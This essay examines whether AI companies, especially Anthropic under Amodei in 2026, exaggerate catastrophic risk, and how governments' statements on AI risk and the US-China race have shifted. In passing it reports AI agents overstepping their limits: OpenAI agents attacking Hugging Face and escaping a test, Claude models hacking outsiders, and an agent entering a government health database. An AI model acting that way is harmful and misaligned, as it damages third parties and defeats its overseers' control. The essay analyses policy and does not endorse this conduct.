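Some AI companies ask for rules that would suit them better than their rivals, but there is little evidence that they exaggerate their concern about catastrophe. The best test case is the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in the months around his company's stock market listing.

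### Capture, sales and distraction

Critics attribute three motives to companies that warn of catastrophe. The best known is regulatory capture. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. That same month Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic of the same thing in 2025. According to ABC News, in 2026 he dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

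The argument that AI companies overstate risk to burden their rivals is a serious one. A leading developer already employs testers, security engineers and lawyers, so a law that requires them costs it little and raises its rivals' costs. To make the case for such a law, the developer only has to describe an uncertain danger as worse or closer than it believes, and nobody can check what it believes.

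Other critics suspect that the companies' warnings are a form of advertising. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a blogger's defence of the companies' sincerity, summarises the critics' idea: if AI is smart enough to kill everyone, it must be smart enough to do a customer's office work.

A third group thinks the warnings distract from harms that are already happening. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives respond to evidence of harm by talking about future catastrophe, much as tobacco companies responded to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. In March 2023 Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of the executives observed it.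 At the time, European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing, and he thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it together. His theory also fits the outcome poorly, because the AI Act kept its rules on present harms and gained extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so concern about catastrophe added to the companies' burden. He observes that even nuclear power companies always minimised the risk of catastrophe, which can also support the opposite conclusion. If dangerous industries normally gain by minimising danger, sincere worry is a simpler explanation for an industry that emphasises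 it than a strategy nobody had tried before.

Of the three motives, only regulatory capture requires a binding law that burdens rivals. A company seeking publicity would rather stress its model's power than its disobedience. A company trying to distract legislators would want them to accept voluntary promises about distant dangers and drop rules on present harms, which would lighten safety burdens for the whole industry.

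### What Amodei asked for in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

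He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but the other two depended on competitors and governments.

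A company that does not fear AI could still want to coordinate with its competitors. If two labs would have the same customers whether or not they raced, an agreement to slow down would save both of them the money they spend on racing, even if AI posed no danger. Competition law normally stops rivals from making such agreements, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no company would have to fall behind for being careful, which is the usual reason for a common rule.

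In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". A law requiring evaluators would require competitors to do what Anthropic had already chosen to do. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, because they will want jobs at the company if it pays them poorly and depend on it if it pays them well. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. If he is right, Anthropic could gain a reputation for accepting scrutiny without receiving much.

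### The draft bill that leaked in October

Anthropic was also lobbying privately. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

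Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and thought the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

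The draft bill fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, because a company trying to burden its rivals would have written a stricter one. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft included a revenue threshold of $500 million. If the main duties applied only above that threshold, as in California, small rivals would have escaped them. The high bar for blocking a model would have protected every large developer, including OpenAI and Google.

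The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit its own burden. Its last edit was on September 29, 17 days after Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet. A requirement that danger be imminent suits a familiar hazard better than one that developers say they don't understand. The remedy doesn't match Amodei's warning, but this doesn't show that he privately thought the danger was smaller than he said.

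### Five principles in November

By November 30, Anthropic's public position was stricter than its draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law built on five principles. The table compares them with what Anthropic was already doing and adds a judgement about who would bear most of the new burden.

| Proposed duty | What Anthropic already did | Who would bear most of the new burden |
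|---|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Published risk reports | Developers that publish less |
| Pass mandatory tests by government or licensed testers, with government power to block training, internal use or release | Held back some releases by its own choice | Every frontier developer, including Anthropic |
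| Admit embedded evaluators | Had begun working with them | Developers without evaluators |
| Obey a speed limit on using AI to improve AI | Waited 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research | Developers that rely most on AI for research, including Anthropic |
| Obey a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Depends on the design |

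Risk assessments and evaluators fit the capture theory well because Anthropic had already paid much of their cost. The speed limit fits it badly because Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and a company in that position has a lot to lose from such a limit.

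The industry-wide limit could protect the leader if it fixed each developer's rate of progress, or help the others if it set a single ceiling for all developers. Amodei's wording allows either, and the choice would matter more to Anthropic's rivals than anything else on the list.

He also wanted the government to stop chip shipments to China and block its remote access to data centres. Those measures would burden Chinese developers and American chip makers, and would make a slowdown safer for the companies that agreed to it. Someone who sincerely feared authoritarian control of AI would ask for the same measures.

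Two of Amodei's proposals went further than a company seeking protection would want. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His position on the states was stronger than the leaked draft's, so critics could reasonably credit the backlash for the change. Congress had not acted on any of his proposals, and they met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

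### What Anthropic gave up

The six-week delay moved the start of the next model's training from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

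Suppose the delay costs a company 30 and a law that burdened its rivals would be worth 100. A company that wasn't worried would then delay to help pass the law only if this raised the law's chances by more than 30 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto any AI law, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, although another academic thought some Republicans might cooperate.

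Reputation is a more plausible motive. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. By his account, Anthropic benefits from caution, so the delay is weaker evidence of worry than it would be if the company gained nothing from it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay to one model offsets only a little of that speedup.

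### How rivals responded

*'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman wrote on the day of the September essay that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk posted "Dario is right". By Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), it took nine hours for the four biggest labs to endorse a slower pace. Hassabis had already offered conditional support for a pause.

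The leaders of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Amodei's proposal, which would be surprising if it was designed to hurt their companies. Perhaps they shared his concern, expected to gain from a collective slowdown, or saw no harm in agreeing with a proposal that Congress was unlikely to adopt. Their statements alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Google DeepMind's conduct is a reason for caution. On November 29, the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement, the company credited that practice for a leap in its Gemini models.

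OpenAI could also point to its training pause, and its representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing with Anthropic and Google. How much the pause proves depends on how long it lasted and what it delayed. OpenAI had a practical reason to pause, since its agents had just broken out of a test.

### Warnings before and after a listing

The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed draft listing documents in early June. Amodei published a long essay on AI policy around the same time. The September essay came out while the company was preparing to sell shares. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), trading began on November 19. The second essay came out 11 days later.

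Almost any warning would look suspiciously well timed in a year with that many corporate milestones. The September essay also followed the attack on Hugging Face, and came a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). Those events explain the essay's timing at least as well as the milestones do.

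The content of these essays is better evidence of whether they are advertising than their date is. Investors may like to hear that a model is powerful, but they have little reason to welcome a law that lets officials block its release. Customers can test a model's usefulness for themselves, and few want agents that attack targets without being asked. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had also happened at Anthropic. The advertising theory fits the Mythos announcement, which was about a model's skill, better than it fits these essays.

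### The case for sincerity

Alexander first replies that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented at major conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

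The survey shows that companies did not invent the concern. It can't show whether they report their own level of concern accurately, because an executive who privately put the risk at 3 percent could say 20 percent and still sound like many academics. The figures also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by the same team, the median answer was 5 percent for one wording of the extinction question and 10 percent for another.

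Alexander also points out that some executives were worried about AI long before they had companies to protect. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. His 2017 remarks are the most useful part of the historical record because they cover the remedy as well as the danger. The coordination he proposed in 2026 resembles what he wanted then, before Anthropic existed.

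Early sincerity still doesn't rule out later exaggeration. A person who thought in 2013 that AI might destroy humanity could think in 2026 that it probably won't, and keep repeating the warning because his company benefits. A remedy can also be unfair even if the person proposing it is sincere. Amodei believes that a careful company can raise the whole industry's standards, and can do so more effectively if it is in the lead, so he would see Anthropic's commercial success as good for safety. He would then have both safety and commercial reasons to support many of the same laws, and might be unable to tell which had persuaded him.

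People who left AI companies are better witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Their sacrifices prove only their own beliefs, but if executives privately thought the danger was slight, some of the people who left on bad terms would probably have said so. In all of Alexander's examples, the accusation is that the companies took a real danger too lightly.

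Another common reply is that much of the industry opposes safety rules. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over the September proposals, and earlier campaigns against state laws attracted pledges of more than $100 million. This opposition disproves an industry-wide plot to exaggerate the danger, but it does little to show that any one company is sincere. Firms that expect a rule to hurt them would oppose it whether or not the company backing it believed its own warnings.

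### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, a new version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of nine complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility.

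The change may suggest that Anthropic meant its warnings, though many critics take it as proof that it never did. A company that doubts it will ever reach the danger point loses little by promising to pause there. Suppose a pause would cost 100, and promising one earns goodwill worth 5. A company that sees a 1 percent chance of having to pause expects to lose 1, so it leaves the promise in place. A company that puts the chance at 30 percent expects to lose 30, so it drops the promise. However, an unworried company might also drop the promise if it expected to cross the thresholds and thought they were too strict.

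Calvin also listed a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had hacked outsiders. Anthropic played down the danger by blaming a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, an explanation it later retreated from. A firm that wanted to burden its rivals might well say that AI in general is gravely dangerous but its own models are safe, so the letter fits the capture theory better than the dropped promise does. But Amodei's September essay described Anthropic's incidents as part of the same problem as OpenAI's.

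Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

On November 18, the day before the listing, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to its newsletter *AISN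 #86* (2026).

People sometimes cite the statement alongside the capture accusation, but its signers share a different complaint, that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Critics like Mowshowitz go further and think Anthropic understates the risk. He considers Amodei too optimistic for assuming that careful management can make it very small.

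### What the accusers have to gain

Those who accuse AI companies of exaggerating have interests of their own. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Ng invests in AI startups, many of which depend on the free models he wants to protect. Sacks is a venture capitalist serving an administration that has tied economic growth to the industry. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, dismissed Anthropic's Mythos announcement as marketing in April but endorsed Amodei's warning five months later. AlgorithmWatch doesn't sell AI, but it competes for political attention with people who worry about extinction.

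The defenders aren't neutral either. The Center for AI Safety campaigns for stricter rules, and Alexander helped Kokotajlo write a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. If a motive were enough to discredit a claim, almost nobody in this argument could be believed. Ng, for instance, could be right that licences would hurt open-source developers, even though he would gain from avoiding them.

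### Telling exaggeration from alarm

Internal estimates of the risk would be the best evidence. If Anthropic's executives had told colleagues in September 2026 that a swarm capable of seizing the internet was years away, Amodei's forecast would have been an overstatement. If the private estimates were similar to his forecast, he would not have been exaggerating, even if the forecast later proved wrong. Outsiders can also partly check the forecast itself. It implies that by September 2027 models should be able to run very large attacks on their own, and evaluators can measure that ability without waiting for an attack. If the forecast proved far off, that would count against Amodei's judgement, but only repeated errors in the same direction would suggest a motive.

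Anthropic's revised bill will be another test of its motives. If Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, it would press hardest for duties it already meets, such as hosting embedded evaluators, and resist those that would burden it most. If it is sincerely worried, it should accept a lower threshold for blocking models, evaluators it doesn't pay, and a limit on development speed that constrains it while it is ahead. It should also keep warning about the risk if Congress turns to a rule that would slow Anthropic more than anyone else.

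## How have governments' statements about AI risk changed?

In joint statements, governments described catastrophic AI risk in growing detail in 2023 and 2024, then stopped mentioning it. By September 2026 leading governments openly disagreed about it. Britain's foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that AI executives' warnings were right, nine days after President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Governments often softened their language while trying to attract AI investment. But the sharpest change came in the United States with a new president, who may never have shared his predecessor's view of the danger.

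### Four summits

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Britain hosted the first of a series of international AI summits. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. The table compares the declaration with the main texts from the next three summits.

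| Summit | Language on the gravest risks | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including from models that could "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | No mention of catastrophic harm | About 60 parties, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined |
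| New Delhi, February 2026 | No mention of catastrophic harm; called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The Bletchley declaration required almost nothing of the governments that signed it. It encouraged developers to be open about how they tested for dangerous abilities, but it set no limits and allowed each country's approach to differ according to "national circumstances". A government that privately thought the danger was slight could sign it to please the hosts. In Seoul, ministers went a little further and agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. The United States signed even though those thresholds would mostly have burdened American companies, but the text was not binding.

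The later hosts had more to gain from talking about growth. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, promised $100 billion for data centres during the New Delhi summit. The summits' names also changed, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit.

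Still, a missing phrase is weak evidence of what any one government believed. A text that dozens of governments have to accept tends to leave out whatever one of them strongly dislikes, and the later summits covered many more subjects. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. Its second edition came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit and still discussed loss of control at length, so the subject had partly moved to a different document.

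### Washington from Biden to Vance

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that described AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about their plans and safety test results. Its definition of a risky model included one that could escape human control by deceiving people.

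Biden's government stood to gain from treating the danger as serious. It had tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks before the executive order, and the order let it arrive at the Bletchley summit with its own rules instead of following Britain's lead. The order was also easy to issue, since it required reports but didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. In December 2024 the United States convened a Security Council meeting on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in governing the technology.

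Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The next day he stood beside OpenAI's Sam Altman to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President Vance ranked the danger below other concerns without denying it. He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", but added that safety concerns had not all gone "out the window". He also suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be trying to protect themselves from competitors.

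In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The renamed center continued to be responsible for testing models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks in the same fields, while also aiming to reduce federal scrutiny of the industry.

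That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than American ones, and Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A leading state that wanted to shift safety burdens would probably talk this way, but the test results could also have been accurate.

### The "hoax" posts

On September 13, 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump about the call. He said that "we can put guardrails", but that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

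Trump had a lot at stake. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that stocks slipped that morning because slower AI development could reduce demand for chips and data centres. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that Trump believed America was winning the race with China and saw the AI boom as his own achievement.

The midterm elections, then seven weeks away, are a less convincing motive. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that voters were turning against AI and data centres and that members of Congress were under growing pressure to act. A president who cared only about votes might have promised some modest safeguards. Trump instead accused Democrats of stoking the panic, which may have appealed to his own supporters.

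The Trump administration also gave conflicting accounts of why AI executives were asking for regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks again accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, and pointed out that they faced lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If Trump was right that regulation would ruin the companies, the obvious explanation is that the executives believed their own warnings.

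Over the next three weeks, the administration promoted AI's power while still dismissing its danger. On September 29, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the federal government began saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate. AI researchers had long used it for systems that might escape human control, but Trump used it as praise. The same day, six companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Vance welcomed the chance to work with companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

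### Britain and the European Union

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He also said he would not rush to regulate. Hosting the Bletchley summit brought Britain prestige, and his warning placed no obligations on British companies.

The Labour Party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, then delayed the bill. Press reports linked the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration. The government was also seeking investment, and in January 2025 it announced £14 billion of private spending on data centres and other AI projects. On February 14, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

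The institute stopped working on bias and free speech but kept working on catastrophic risks, though its new name looked like a retreat. Ministers told it to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and it continued to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. The word "security" was probably more welcome in Washington, where "safety" had become associated with Biden.

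Britain's language later grew stronger under the same party. The deputy prime minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). By 2026 the government was backing a hardware plan and a sovereign AI fund, according to a minister in the debate published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Those investments gave Britain a reason to avoid raising alarm. But the most capable models came from American and Chinese companies, so Britain could call for global safety standards knowing that foreign companies would bear most of the burden.

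In the European Union, the best-known change was to a rule rather than to statements about the danger. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal didn't postpone the duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August 2025. It is therefore not a sign that the Commission had become less worried about catastrophe.

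The Commission had economic reasons for easing other rules. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, blamed Europe's weakness in technology partly on regulation. At the Paris summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Yet in May 2025 she said that AI might approach human reasoning as early as 2026, decades sooner than officials had once assumed. Like the companies that fought California's bills, the Commission could argue for lighter rules because of their cost without calling AI harmless.

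### The Security Council in September 2026

On September 23, 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate that month, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

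Amodei and Altman both told the Council that AI could escape human control. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," said Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary. He promised to put common global standards at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global governance. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported these exchanges in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*

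China's ambassador called for equal attention to development and security. According to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency, Russia's deputy ambassador said that human control over AI came first but that each state should decide on its own controls. In these accounts, the five permanent members disagreed about who should make the rules, but none called the danger imaginary. Even Kratsios did not repeat his president's claim of a hoax.

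Comparing speeches in the same chamber reduces the effect of a changing audience. The American position changed between December 2024, when Biden's secretary of state chaired a meeting on AI, and September 2025, when Kratsios said his government "totally" rejected efforts to impose global governance (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). It then stayed much the same for a year, despite a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

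France's position changed too. In 2023 it opposed binding European rules for foundation models, which could have burdened the French developer Mistral. A global regime aimed at the most dangerous systems would mostly burden American and Chinese companies, so France could support it with less burden on its own industry. But France also had much stronger evidence of danger by the time its position changed, which could also explain the shift. Only its response to a proposal that was strict on Mistral would distinguish the two explanations.

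### New leaders, honest doubt and new evidence

The change of governing party explains the US government's shift in January 2025 better than a change in the evidence does. Biden and Trump may both have said what they believed. Burden-shifting alone explains the shift poorly, because the United States led the world in AI under both presidents. But Biden warned of the danger when the proposed rules were light, whereas Trump dismissed it when executives were asking for a slowdown, so Trump had more to lose by admitting concern.

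A change of party explains much less of the shift in Britain. The Labour government softened its language on AI risk in early 2025 and strengthened it by September 2026. In between, AI agents misbehaved in ways that governments could verify. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions during their attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc also reports an earlier incident in May and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached outsiders' systems. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

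Two honest governments can see the same evidence and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose the incidents would be twice as likely if advanced AI were very hard to control. A government that had put the chance of AI being very hard to control at 30 percent should raise its estimate to about 46 percent. A government that had put it at 1 percent should raise its estimate only to about 2 percent, and could still sincerely dismiss the danger.

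Trump's record fits sincere doubt fairly well. He has favoured rapid AI development throughout his second term and also calls climate change a hoax, so he might well have rejected these warnings even if no data centres were at stake. His consistency makes a recent change of belief unlikely, but it doesn't prove that he means what he says, because a politician who habitually calls inconvenient warnings hoaxes might do so whether or not he believes they are.

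### When conduct and words diverge

Three months before the hoax posts, Trump had signed an order on testing frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order set up a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they release them to trusted partners, though companies can decline.

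That same month, the administration banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because no federal AI safety law authorized the ban. In September Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, even though he was calling this kind of danger a hoax.

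The safety measures a government accepts or rejects can put rough limits on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000. Testing costs 2 and has a one in five chance of preventing it, while a slowdown costs 100 and would remove the remaining danger. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent, and adding a slowdown is worthwhile only if the chance is above 12.5 percent. A government that tests but refuses to slow down is acting as if the chance is between 1 and 12.5 percent.

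The lower limit no longer holds if testing is useful for other reasons. Hacking tools threaten banks and hospitals even if AI never threatens humanity, and an intelligence agency may want to see a powerful tool before anyone else does. A government could therefore run these tests while believing that an AI takeover is impossible. The ban is also ambiguous, because Anthropic bore the cost and already had a poor relationship with the administration.

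Trump's plans for a new government body were just as ambiguous. On September 19 he promised an "AI Force" to look out for the "bad" aspects of AI, while repeating that the fears were a hoax and that existing law was enough (ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026)). He launched it on October 4 as the "Super Intelligence Force". Its first task was to keep America in the lead, though he said it would also protect Americans' interests (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)).

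The United States also negotiated with China over a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. This suggests that the US government thought something serious could go wrong, but not necessarily a catastrophe. Notification could be useful for incidents far short of that, especially if one country might mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

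## Do rival states really ignore AI risk, and what does saying so achieve?

American politicians and companies often argue that the United States can't slow AI development because China wouldn't. Chinese government bodies have published warnings about catastrophic AI risk since 2024, so China doesn't ignore the danger. But it has rejected recent calls to slow down, and nobody knows what it would do if the United States offered equal terms. The argument is useful to anyone who wants to avoid safety burdens, because it can make racing look sensible even to people who fear a catastrophe.

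### A game of restraint

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Each state does best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone does worst. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when *q* is at least one half.

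A government that puts *q*, the chance that its rival will hold back, at 70 percent expects a payoff of 2.8 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it holds back. If someone persuades it that *q* is only 40 percent, it expects 1.6 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it races, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed. A company that wants to defeat a safety rule can therefore concede that AI is dangerous and argue that the rival is unlikely to hold back.

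If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is best whatever the rival does, so the rival's intentions no longer affect the choice. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would still prefer an enforceable agreement, which would give them 4 each instead of 1. In either game, the claim that a rival will race is a reason not to stop alone, but a poor reason to refuse a treaty that could bind the rival.

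### Which game fits AI?

The answer depends on how the prize for winning the race compares with the shared danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build AI that can do most human mental work. If either country rushes, the resulting system is riskier for both.

For example, suppose winning is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Two countries moving at the same speed have equal chances, but one that rushes while the other holds back wins 75 percent of the time. Rushing therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and because winning is worth 8 more than coming second, that increase is worth 2. If the shared harm is 1, each country does best by rushing whatever the other does. If the shared harm is 3, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, as in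 the first game.

With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least the advantage from rushing divided by the shared cost. This threshold is two thirds at a cost of 3 and one third at a cost of 6. A speaker can therefore justify racing by understating either the danger or the rival's willingness to hold back. A government that thinks the cost is 6 and its rival is 50 percent likely to hold back will do so too. It will race if it comes to believe the cost is only 3, or the rival is only 30 percent likely to hold back.

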